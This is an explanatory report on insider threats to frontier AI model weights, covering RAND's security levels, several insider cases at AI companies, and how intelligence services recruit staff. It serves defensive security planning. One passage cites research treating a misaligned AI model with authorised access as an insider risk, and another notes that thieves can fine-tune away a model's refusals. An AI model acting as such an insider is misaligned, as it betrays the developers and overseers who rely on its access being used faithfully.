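# Insider threats to frontier AI model weights from staff with partial access

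## Model weights, insiders and partial access

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of calculations and repeatedly adjusting these numbers to improve the outputs. The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill terabytes of storage and are very expensive to produce. They are stored as computer files that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

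The people best placed to copy a model's weights, or to help someone else copy them, already have a badge or a login. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and suppliers' staff. A careful company gives only a handful of insiders permission to copy the full weights. A much larger group has partial access, meaning they are authorised to do things such as query a model, administer a server or read related code, but not to copy the full weights.

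### What a stolen copy contains

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way. The training software therefore saves the weights at intervals, as checkpoints from which engineers can resume. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model, and an early one is weaker but still took a good part of the training budget to produce. Teams keep old checkpoints for comparison or as a fallback, so a company may have many more sets of weights to guard than it has models on sale. RAND, an American research organisation, lists less secure extra copies of sensitive data as an attack route in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A forgotten checkpoint would fit that description.

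Finished weights spread too. RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect them:

- the systems that train the model
- the research environment, where staff fine-tune finished models (train them further, usually on a smaller set of data)
- internal deployment for the company's own use
- the servers behind the public API (application programming interface), the channel through which customers send queries
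- the premises of other organisations that run the model for themselves

Different people look after each of these, and on another organisation's premises most of them do not work for the developer at all.

A thief who copies a model's finished weights does not have to repeat the work that produced them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, but may be able to infer it from their structure. Research know-how is a separate target, and a stolen technique is of little use to someone who cannot train a model with it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic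 Insights* that a weight file brings "immediate, deployable capability".

Once the weights are stolen, most of the developer's safeguards stop working. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) that the thief can run the model outside the API the developer monitors for misuse, and can fine-tune away its refusals of dangerous requests.

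A developer cannot take back a copy of its model's weights, or switch off or delete the model on someone else's machines. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing visibly goes missing. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

Luisa Rodriguez raised with Nevo the objection that stolen weights soon lose their value because the next generation of models overtakes them. He granted that this matters if the worry is which country has the most capable models, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He thought it didn't matter if the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one. That seems right, at least until models that anyone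 can download become as capable, after which the stolen copy adds little.

The size of model weights gives defenders a natural advantage. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but terabytes of weights take time to move, and RAND expects their size to make copying easier to notice or prevent.

### Who counts as an insider

The US government's *National Insider Threat Policy* of 2012, which the inter-agency National Insider Threat Task Force developed, defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, including people, buildings, equipment and networks. Its definition of "employee" includes contractors, subcontractors and consultants. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a wider definition that covers anyone who has *or had* authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge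 of them. A former engineer who remembers how the storage systems work is an insider under CISA's definition but, strictly read, not under the 2012 policy. The CISA page also lists vendors, custodians and repair staff.

Under both definitions, an insider may cause harm unwittingly. The word "threat" suggests a traitor, but a programme that looks only for traitors will miss much of the risk. Four kinds of insider are worth distinguishing.

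Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows the rules but ignores them, from accidents. Its examples include letting a stranger follow you through a secure door, losing a portable drive and mistyping an email address. The equivalent at an AI company might be an engineer who leaves a checkpoint in unsecured storage over a weekend.

Self-interested insiders act on their own initiative, for gain or out of grievance. CISA mentions people who want to get even over a missed promotion or bonus, and others who steal intellectual property in the false hope of advancing their careers.

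Outsiders also recruit people who already work at the company. CISA calls this a collusive threat, and RAND lists bribery and extortion among the methods. Such an employee may have been honest when interviewed for the job, in which case no background check could have revealed a problem.

An outsider can also plant someone who takes the job in order to steal. RAND calls this candidate placement, and CISA's page has no separate heading for it. Screening before hiring is most likely to work against this kind of insider. Monitoring for changes in behaviour is unlikely to catch them, because they have no earlier period of honest work to compare with.

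CISA also has a category for contractors and vendors, called third-party threats. This category is based on who employs a person, so a contractor can also belong to any of the four kinds. The agency revised its main guide for insider-threat programmes on 9 September 2026. The new material covers remote work and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Remote work and AI deception both plausibly make it easier to plant someone whom no colleague has met.

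In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI model with authorised access poses the same risk as human insiders, and that existing programmes overlook it because most definitions of insiders refer to persons. Their recommendations emphasise testing and continuous monitoring, which apply fairly well to both humans and AI models. Much of the rest of an insider risk programme, such as looking after staff in financial trouble, does not apply to AI models.

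### Grades of partial access

A contractor who writes test questions and rates the answers has the lowest level of access, called black-box access, which means she can only send text to the model and get text back. In an October 2023 statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave third parties this kind of access through an API and did not distribute its unreleased weights beyond itself and Microsoft. Querying still carries some risk. RAND lists model extraction (working out weights from outputs) and distillation (training an imitation on outputs) as attack routes, although its experts agreed that nobody knows how feasible the AI-specific routes are.

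Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, so they need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, including its weights. Sometimes this is full access. It is partial when researchers must work through software that shows them the values they request but cannot export the full set of weights. RAND considers such interfaces practical because most uses of weights do not require free read access to all of them.

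A research engineer who fine-tunes the model changes its weights, and a run can produce a new set about as valuable as the original. Developers also sell fine-tuning to customers, which RAND counts as part of public API deployment. These customers alter a model without ever having a copy of it.

Some people administer the machines that store a model's weights without working on the model itself. A systems administrator at a cloud company may never use the model, but keeping the storage servers running may require her to have rights over the disks that contain its weights.

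Finally, many people help run the model without having permission to open its weights. For example, a software engineer who maintains the code that delivers answers to customers has access to that code, some credentials, design documents and perhaps the server room. A cooling technician has access only to the server room.

The danger posed by someone in any of these jobs depends on how much stands between that person and the file. The administrator may be one permission away from a complete copy, while the interpretability researcher may be several away if the interface is well built. A theft may also take several steps, and an insider need only help with one. When RAND asked experts to rate attack routes, it counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker to steal the weights, even when it gave no full access by itself. Most of what a junior insider could offer an outsider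 is this kind of partial help.

Nevo used a simple calculation to argue, in reply to Rodriguez and Harris, against simply giving more people full access and watching them. Suppose a company has 50 employees with full read access and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36% (Nevo rounds it to 37%). With ten such employees, it would be about 82%. The 98% is hypothetical, and Nevo doubts that any chief executive could honestly claim it for 50 people, so the calculation doesn't estimate how often staff steal weights. It shows how quickly the chance that nobody leaks falls as more people get full access. Employees who lose full access still have jobs to do, and many of them end up with partial access instead.

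### The five security levels

RAND (2024) announced its security scale for model weights alongside the report on 30 May that year. To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack routes. They also defined five classes of attacker by resources and skill, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and experts judged how feasible each route was for each class. The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) correspond one to one with these classes. As a rule, a defence is first required at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against, and each level also includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

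| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Least privilege (each person gets only the access the current task needs, for only as long as needed), access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights stay on servers and off personal devices, vendor security reviews |
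| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Insider-threat programme, restricted interfaces, approval of sensitive actions by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output |
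| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, which mount such operations rarely | Advanced network isolation, including measures not yet feasible in 2024 |

RAND first includes insiders at SL3. It warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but that level does not cover them, so a company that meets SL2 in full is not claiming to be protected against its own staff. SL3 groups insiders with criminal hackers because defending against each costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. An attacker who has taken over an employee's account looks like that employee to the company's systems, so a control that stops a dishonest engineer may also stop the attacker.

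SL3 covers only some insider threats. Each attacker class has all the capacities of the classes below it, so an intelligence service can do whatever a disgruntled employee can, by recruiting one, and can add money, patience and technical support. An engineer acting alone belongs to SL3, but the same engineer working for a capable state belongs, by the logic of the scale, to SL4 or SL5. The company may be unable to tell the two cases apart for a long time.

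The scale is also based on less evidence about insiders than about hacking. Only two of the 32 interviewees specialized in insider threats. The experts' opinions varied widely on human intelligence (such as bribery, extortion and planted candidates) but little on ordinary digital attacks. They generally agreed, however, that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND offers the levels as guidance and says it does not intend to set a compliance standard. It has since set out SL3 in detail, as 262 controls, in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).

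### The parts of a programme

An insider-risk programme is the set of rules, people and tools an organisation uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm by insiders. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US agencies that handle classified information, sets out six parts: a senior official in charge, a trained team, awareness training for the workforce, the team's access to other departments' records, monitoring of network activity, and a central function that combines the information and responds. The Task Force wants personnel, legal, privacy and whistleblower-protection staff involved from the start, alongside security and counterintelligence. An agency begins with a cleared workforce and marked secrets. An AI company usually has neither, so it has to start earlier, by studying what insiders have done and how outsiders, especially intelligence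 services, have approached them. It can then list everyone who can reach the weights and shorten that list. After that, it can screen and support the people who remain on it, manage departures safely, and hold contractors, suppliers and outside testers to matching limits. Monitoring and responding to suspicions come next, because an alert means little until someone has decided who should have access to what. The final step is to test whether these measures work.

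## What insiders at AI companies have done and how staff are approached

Few cases of insiders acting against AI companies are public. Four are detailed enough to learn from, involving a software engineer at Google, an intern at ByteDance, an engineer at xAI and an engineering lead at OpenAI. Only the Google case has led to a criminal conviction. In the other three, the insider has been accused, and the account of what happened comes mainly from an employer or a prosecutor.

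### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the chips, the software that coordinates them and the models they support, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2024 announcement of his arrest, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He had signed a code of conduct, and Google trained all its employees to protect its property.

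Prosecutors alleged that Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Google had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network, but Ding allegedly got past it by changing the form of the material before he moved it.

The chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company, emailed Ding on or about 13 June 2022 about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). This was some three weeks after the first alleged upload. Ding then spent five months in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, whose promotional material referred to Google's computing platform and added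 that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". These dates put the start of the copying before the documented offer, so the case is poor evidence that a foreign company persuaded an honest engineer to steal, though the two sides may have been in touch earlier.

In late 2023, about nineteen months after the first alleged upload, Google learned that Ding had appeared as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. This led its security staff to review surveillance footage, where they saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the favour.

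*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026), from the law firm BakerHostetler, gives a more favorable account of Google's systems. It reports that prosecutors indicated at trial that the company had detected anomalous activity. Both accounts may be right, but neither says Google noticed the uploads while they were happening. Ding was still able to download the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

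Published figures for the amount he took differ widely, but they seem to be counts of different things. The first indictment referred to more than 500 files and a later one to more than 1,000, while the evidence at trial concerned more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets covered the design of Google's chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. All of this would be useful to someone building a data center to train models, but it does not include any model's weights.

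Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. The jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him of all seven counts, finding no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Chhabria had written in June that there was "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan". Some press reports still describe Ding as having stolen for China,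 and a training course that repeats this would be wrong.

The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding was his young son's main carer and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

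### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, announced that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training runs of a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. The company said he tampered with code during June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. According to rumours in China, the sabotage involved 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large models were unaffected.

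In November 2024, ByteDance sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company acknowledged that he had denied the sabotage and blamed others. It has published little about how it identified him.

An intern who works on shared training systems but has no permission to copy weights may still be able to sabotage the training run that produces them. Limits on copying, such as egress limits that cap how much data can leave the systems holding the weights, do not prevent this because a saboteur does not need to take anything out.

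### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. Li had joined early and worked on developing and training Grok, the company's chatbot, so his authorised access reached well into its technical work. xAI alleged that in late July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, having just sold about $7 million of its shares, and resigned a few days later to take a job at OpenAI. It also accused him of trying to cover his tracks.

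xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks later, in a routine review of security logs, and that Li admitted to it when confronted. Li did not respond publicly when xAI sued. In early September 2025 a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI's allegations in the civil suit are not findings against him. xAI described the files as confidential information and trade secrets but did not publicly identify any model weights among them.

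This kind of loss can happen without anyone recruiting an employee. Engineers often move between AI companies, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about departing staff, according to an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineering lead in July 2025. He had worked at Meta for several years and had since become a venture partner at Raed Ventures, a Riyadh investment firm, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan*. Despite his lead role, he was not authorized to enter a particular executive conference room in San Francisco or join meetings there.

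Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in that room. The company concluded that someone had installed it two days earlier. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room many times before the discovery, and he had allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership met. Prosecutors allege in the complaint that someone also used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about building such a recorder, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*.

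OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. He is charged only under a statute against intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. Officials nevertheless spoke of national security from the start. In a filing of 18 October, prosecutors alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, as reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also cited a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers answered that he had a US naturalisation interview on 6 November, had lived in the country for 15 years and would put up $1 million in assets.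 Judge Alex Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk.

In November, however, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

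At the same hearing, though, the prosecutor described 540 recordings found on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineering lead may have such material for good reasons, so having it does not prove theft. If prosecutors are right about the recordings, the recording may have gone on for longer than the two days that the hidden device went unnoticed. Prosecutors also objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026).

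Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his first lawyers called the allegations wholly out of character. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defence wants to postpone it.

### What the four cases involved

| Case | Role and authorised access | Target | Time unnoticed | What exposed it | Legal position, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Software engineer; confidential files on data-centre hardware and software | Designs and documents | About 19 months from first alleged upload | An investor pitch in Beijing, then badge footage | Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage; sentenced; appealing |
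| Intern, ByteDance | Intern; his team's training work | Training runs of a research project (alleged sabotage) | Up to two months, by the company's account | Little published | Dismissed; sued in November 2024; denies it |
| Li, xAI | Engineer; development and training of Grok | Confidential technical files (alleged) | About two weeks, by xAI's account | Review of security logs | Accused in a civil suit |
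| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineering lead; no right to enter the room | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Two days for the hidden device | Staff found the device | Charged under a recording statute only; pleaded not guilty; on bond |

The table does not include model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication of improper access to its weights, source code or customer data in the Alfozan case, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which relayed a *Fortune* report. As of late November 2026, no employee has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading developer's weights.

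The closest cases to theft by staff with partial access are the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted. In both, the developer had already given copies of the model to outsiders. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before it appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. These people may count as insiders under the broad definition, since they had authorised access, but they already had the model file, which is far more than partial access.

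No theft of weights by an employee has come to light, and the record doesn't show why. Developers may protect weights better than documents. OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that its main shared code store does not contain its weights. Weights are also large files, which makes them harder to steal. Ding needed designs to attract investors, so he had less reason to take weights. It is also possible that someone has copied weights without anyone noticing, or that a company noticed and didn't disclose it.

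Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters in the same report that anyone with access to the shared code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code was so dense that it may once have discouraged snoopers. AI agents can now search it, so broad read access matters more than it did when finding anything took weeks. In a small example of this change, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool questions such as which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

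All four people were caught, or at least accused, which limits what anyone can conclude from their cases. Ding advertised what he had at an investor conference. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, called it a "marketing spree" in The Wire China. An engineer who copied the same files and said nothing would not have come to Google's attention this way and would not be in the table. A company therefore cannot use these cases to estimate what share of its staff are malicious, how long a careful thief stays hidden, or how many thieves work for governments.

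They also reflect who investigates and what they look for. Companies may dismiss people without telling anyone, while federal prosecutors have made foreign theft a priority. Besides Ding and Alfozan, prosecutors have accused three engineers of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies and of sending data to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. A handful of prosecutions chosen partly for their foreign links cannot show that nationality predicts theft, and nearly all of the many foreign nationals at leading American developers appear in no case. Some Trump administration officials nonetheless regard AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability in itself. The cases also leave out contractors, such as the one who gained access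 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

### How outsiders approach AI staff

The approaches with the best evidence are job offers. Rongshu offered Ding a senior title and told potential investors that he owned 20% of its stock. According to prosecutors, the Saudi royal wrote to Alfozan that his country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", a common way to agree. Neither message would look odd in the inbox of an engineer who hears from recruiters every week, and accepting such an offer is normally legal. But Ding worked for Rongshu and then Zhisuan without telling Google. He also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes China uses to encourage people to bring their skills to the country, though his application is not evidence that anyone approached him.

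Paid consulting is a slower way to recruit staff because it starts with work that seems harmless. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned current and former government employees that foreign intelligence services, particularly China's, were posing online as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks. A year later Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, described online recruitment aimed at trade secrets as well as at workers with security clearances, according to Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment'* (2026). That page is a machine-written summary of his remarks, so it is good evidence of what he warned about but weak evidence of the details. Neither warning was specifically about staff at AI developers, but the method would transfer easily because AI researchers are used to being asked for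 expert opinions.

Criminal groups also recruit insiders. BakerHostetler describes some that contact dissatisfied, demoted or recently laid-off workers on LinkedIn and dark-web forums, offer them a share of ransom payments or data sales, and supply the tools. A short-term contractor or an engineer on notice would fit that description better than a well-paid researcher.

Approaches through friendship and romance appear mostly in the companies' own training. OpenAI has told staff about a spy who kept turning up with a child at a San Francisco playground, befriended an employee who was there with their own child, and asked about work. To warn staff about seduction, OpenAI has also told them how a foreign intelligence service sent one woman, then another, then a young man to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. People familiar with the sessions described them to the *Wall Street Journal*, which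 reported that Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

The playground story is a training scenario, and the report does not establish that it happened to anyone at OpenAI. Companies choose such stories because people remember them. The stories reflect what security teams fear, but they are little evidence of how often such approaches happen, and no public AI case has yet centred on a romance or a planted friend. Staff also learn in the sessions to leave clothing with the company logo at the office, use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards in case an outsider has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff, who could read them without a login.

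Estimates of how common this is deserve suspicion. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the *Journal* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, but the *Journal*'s report gives no basis for the figure.

A case at Twitter provides firmer evidence that a foreign state has paid for a technology worker's ordinary access. In 2022, a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to criticism of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar help, but he left the United States before they could charge him. The Saudis wanted user data rather than technology. The reported pattern, in which an outsider finds someone with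 useful access, cultivates them and then pays them, resembles the recruitment cycle that intelligence services have long taught their officers.

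## How intelligence services have recruited junior staff

The CIA trains its officers to find and run spies in six steps, which it calls the agent recruitment cycle. Burkett described the steps in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, published in the agency's journal in 2013. He uses "case officer" for someone who works for the intelligence service and "agent" for the person who agrees to spy for it.

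### The recruitment cycle

Spotting, or identifying people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know, can begin before those people have any secrets to give. Liren Lai and Yuance Chen worked for China's main foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. They obtained photographs and videos of recruits and sailors inside a US Navy recruiting station, and Chen kept biographical details of service members who might be worth targeting, according to IANS's *Two Chinese agents jailed in US military case* (2026). Both men pleaded guilty, and each received a 30-month sentence on 30 October 2026. When it charged them, the Justice Department (2025) also alleged that the ministry had taught Chen how to engage future sailors.

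The case officer next checks whether the person really has the access, and starts to work out their motives, weaknesses and suitability. A friend can often do this better than a stranger. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), cites an indictment alleging that Marta Velazquez was already a Cuban agent when she met Ana Montes at graduate school in 1984, and that she assessed and recruited her fellow student. Montes became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and pleaded guilty to espionage in 2002. Velazquez had moved to Sweden, out of reach of extradition, so the allegations against her were still untested when Herbig wrote.

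During development, the case officer builds a relationship and tries out small requests. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman with a handler in China, took a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. Kuo asked him for open-source reports, and later for restricted and classified ones. He also raised the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm, which appealed to Bergersen because he was thinking about retirement. Bergersen believed that his information was going to Taiwan. Intelligence officers call this deception a false flag. Bergersen wasn't junior, but the same method can be used on anyone who has some access and something they hope to gain.

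The recruitment itself is the moment when the person agrees to spy. Burkett quotes the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, which advised its officers to let the other person make the first concrete suggestions and to leave themselves a way out if the answer was no.

Handling covers everything after recruitment, including training, tasks, meetings and pay. According to the indictment, Velazquez and Montes travelled to Cuba in 1985, where instructors taught them to receive coded radio messages and gave them practice polygraph tests. The cycle ends when the case officer passes the agent to a colleague or breaks off contact.

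Some spies, known as "walk-ins", skip most of this process by offering secrets to a foreign service that hasn't approached them. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* contrasts them with agents whom a case officer has slowly led towards recruitment, and suggests that the slow route can build loyalty.

### What a junior employee can offer

Seniority is a poor guide to what information someone can steal. John Walker was a cryptographic radioman in the US Navy, which gave him access to coded communications. He ran a spy ring for 20 years until he was caught in 1985. Outrage over the case led to a commission on security practices and then to the founding of PERSEREC.

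Randy Jeffries was a messenger for a Washington company that transcribed testimony for federal agencies and congressional committees, some of it classified Secret or Top Secret. He had worked there for two months. He had no security clearance, having lost an FBI clerk's job and spent several years in drug rehabilitation. His duties included destroying old papers by tearing them into four pieces and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. Instead, he took a pile of classified pages home and called the Soviet Military Office to offer them. The FBI noticed his visits there, and its agents posed as Soviets to arrange a meeting. By then he had handed over more than 40 pages as samples.

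Jeffries did not need to read or understand the testimony, because he could take whole documents. He also avoided the scrutiny a cleared official would have faced, partly because his employer had lied to government auditors about its procedures.

Junior staff can also be cheap. Jeffries asked for $5,000. Jinchao Wei, a sailor whose case follows, received a little over $12,000 in 18 months. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, made an estimated $2.7 million from Moscow. The payments aren't directly comparable, because Ames gave up far more valuable secrets, but a service can afford to pay many people at Wei's rate and lose little if most prove useless.

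Flattery may also work better on people who get little attention from their employer. Burkett tells case officers to look for low self-esteem and a feeling of being undervalued. An officer passed over for promotion could feel this way too, but junior staff have more reasons to.

All this explains why junior staff would be attractive, but it doesn't show that services prefer them. Among the military spies in Herbig's data who started in the 1980s, 28 of 35 held one of the six lowest enlisted ranks. But armed forces have many more people in those ranks than officers, so one would expect a similar majority even if rank made no difference. Many of these young men also volunteered to spy, so no service had chosen them.

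### Spies who planned ahead

Some people decide to spy before they have access to secrets. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a Washington couple disillusioned with American politics, began spying for Cuba in 1978. Their Cuban recruiter directed Kendall to look for a job that would give him classified access, such as one at the CIA or the State Department. He obtained a State Department post with a clearance in 1985. He memorised information or took notes at work, and Gwendolyn, who never had classified access, transcribed them at home. They continued for three decades. The FBI began looking for a spy at the State Department in 2006 and caught the couple in 2009, when an undercover agent posed as a Cuban who wanted them to resume spying.

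In 1985, while a student in Air Force training, Edward Buchanan offered to sell classified information to the East Germans and the Soviets. He had none to sell, but investigators learned that he planned to start spying as soon as he received his clearance. A court martial sentenced him to 30 months.

If the indictment is right, Montes was recruited before she began her career in intelligence, as these two were. Monitoring for changes in behaviour would have had the same weakness against all three as it has against planted candidates.

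### Jinchao Wei

Wei joined the US Navy, became an American citizen and served on the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship, as a machinist's mate with the enlisted rank of petty officer second class. His clearance gave him access to sensitive information about the ship's weapons, propulsion and desalination systems. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China* describes his recruitment in unusual detail because the jury saw his messages.

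On 14 February 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Wei on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. Eight days later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man was "extremely suspicious" and was offering $500. The man wanted Wei to walk the pier every day and report which ships were docked. Wei said that this was obviously espionage, and his friend suggested deleting the contact. The next day, Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app that he thought was safer.

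From March 2022 he sent photographs, videos and the locations of ships. He later sent about 60 technical and operating manuals, many with export-control warnings on their covers, which he took from restricted Navy computer systems. If all the money was for the manuals, he received about $200 for each. His handler, whom he called "Big Brother Andy", gave him a new phone and computer, had him write receipts by hand, and offered to bring him and his mother to China.

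The FBI arrested Wei in August 2023 as he arrived for work. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how investigators found him. A jury convicted him of six crimes in August 2025, including espionage, and acquitted him of naturalisation fraud. A judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison in January 2026.

Wei's lawyer played down the stakes, calling him "young and naive" and the material outdated maintenance manuals for a broken, obsolete ship, as quoted in CBS News' *Former U.S. Navy sailor gets more than 16 years for selling secrets*. In a letter to the judge, Wei wrote that he had considered the man a friend, and blamed introversion and loneliness. Wei had an obvious reason to write this while awaiting sentence, though his account fits the nickname.

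The Navy had recently trained Wei to recognise foreign recruitment, and he knew it was happening to him. He had also read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of espionage. He went ahead anyway, even after he told a friend, who gave him sensible advice.

### MICE and RASCLS

According to Burkett, a CIA case officer who is asked why people spy is likely to answer with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion. Ego includes the wish for revenge on an employer.

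Burkett thinks this scheme is no longer useful. He argues that it explains only superficially why someone starts spying, and does little to explain why they continue for years. He says it also encourages case officers to look for weaknesses they can use to control agents. An officer who mistakes a committed agent for a mercenary may threaten to cut off the money, and so turn a partner into hired help. Burkett disapproves of coercion because it produces resentful agents who do just enough to avoid punishment.

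He proposes to replace MICE with RASCLS, six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- **Reciprocation.** People feel obliged to repay favours, so a case officer might start by helping with a visa.
- **Authority.** People tend to comply with someone who seems to have position, money or expertise behind them.
- **Scarcity.** An opportunity looks more valuable when it may soon disappear.
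- **Commitment and consistency.** Someone who has handed over a harmless internal document, classically the office telephone directory, finds it easier to justify handing over the next one.
- **Liking.** People trust those who resemble them and who seem to understand them.
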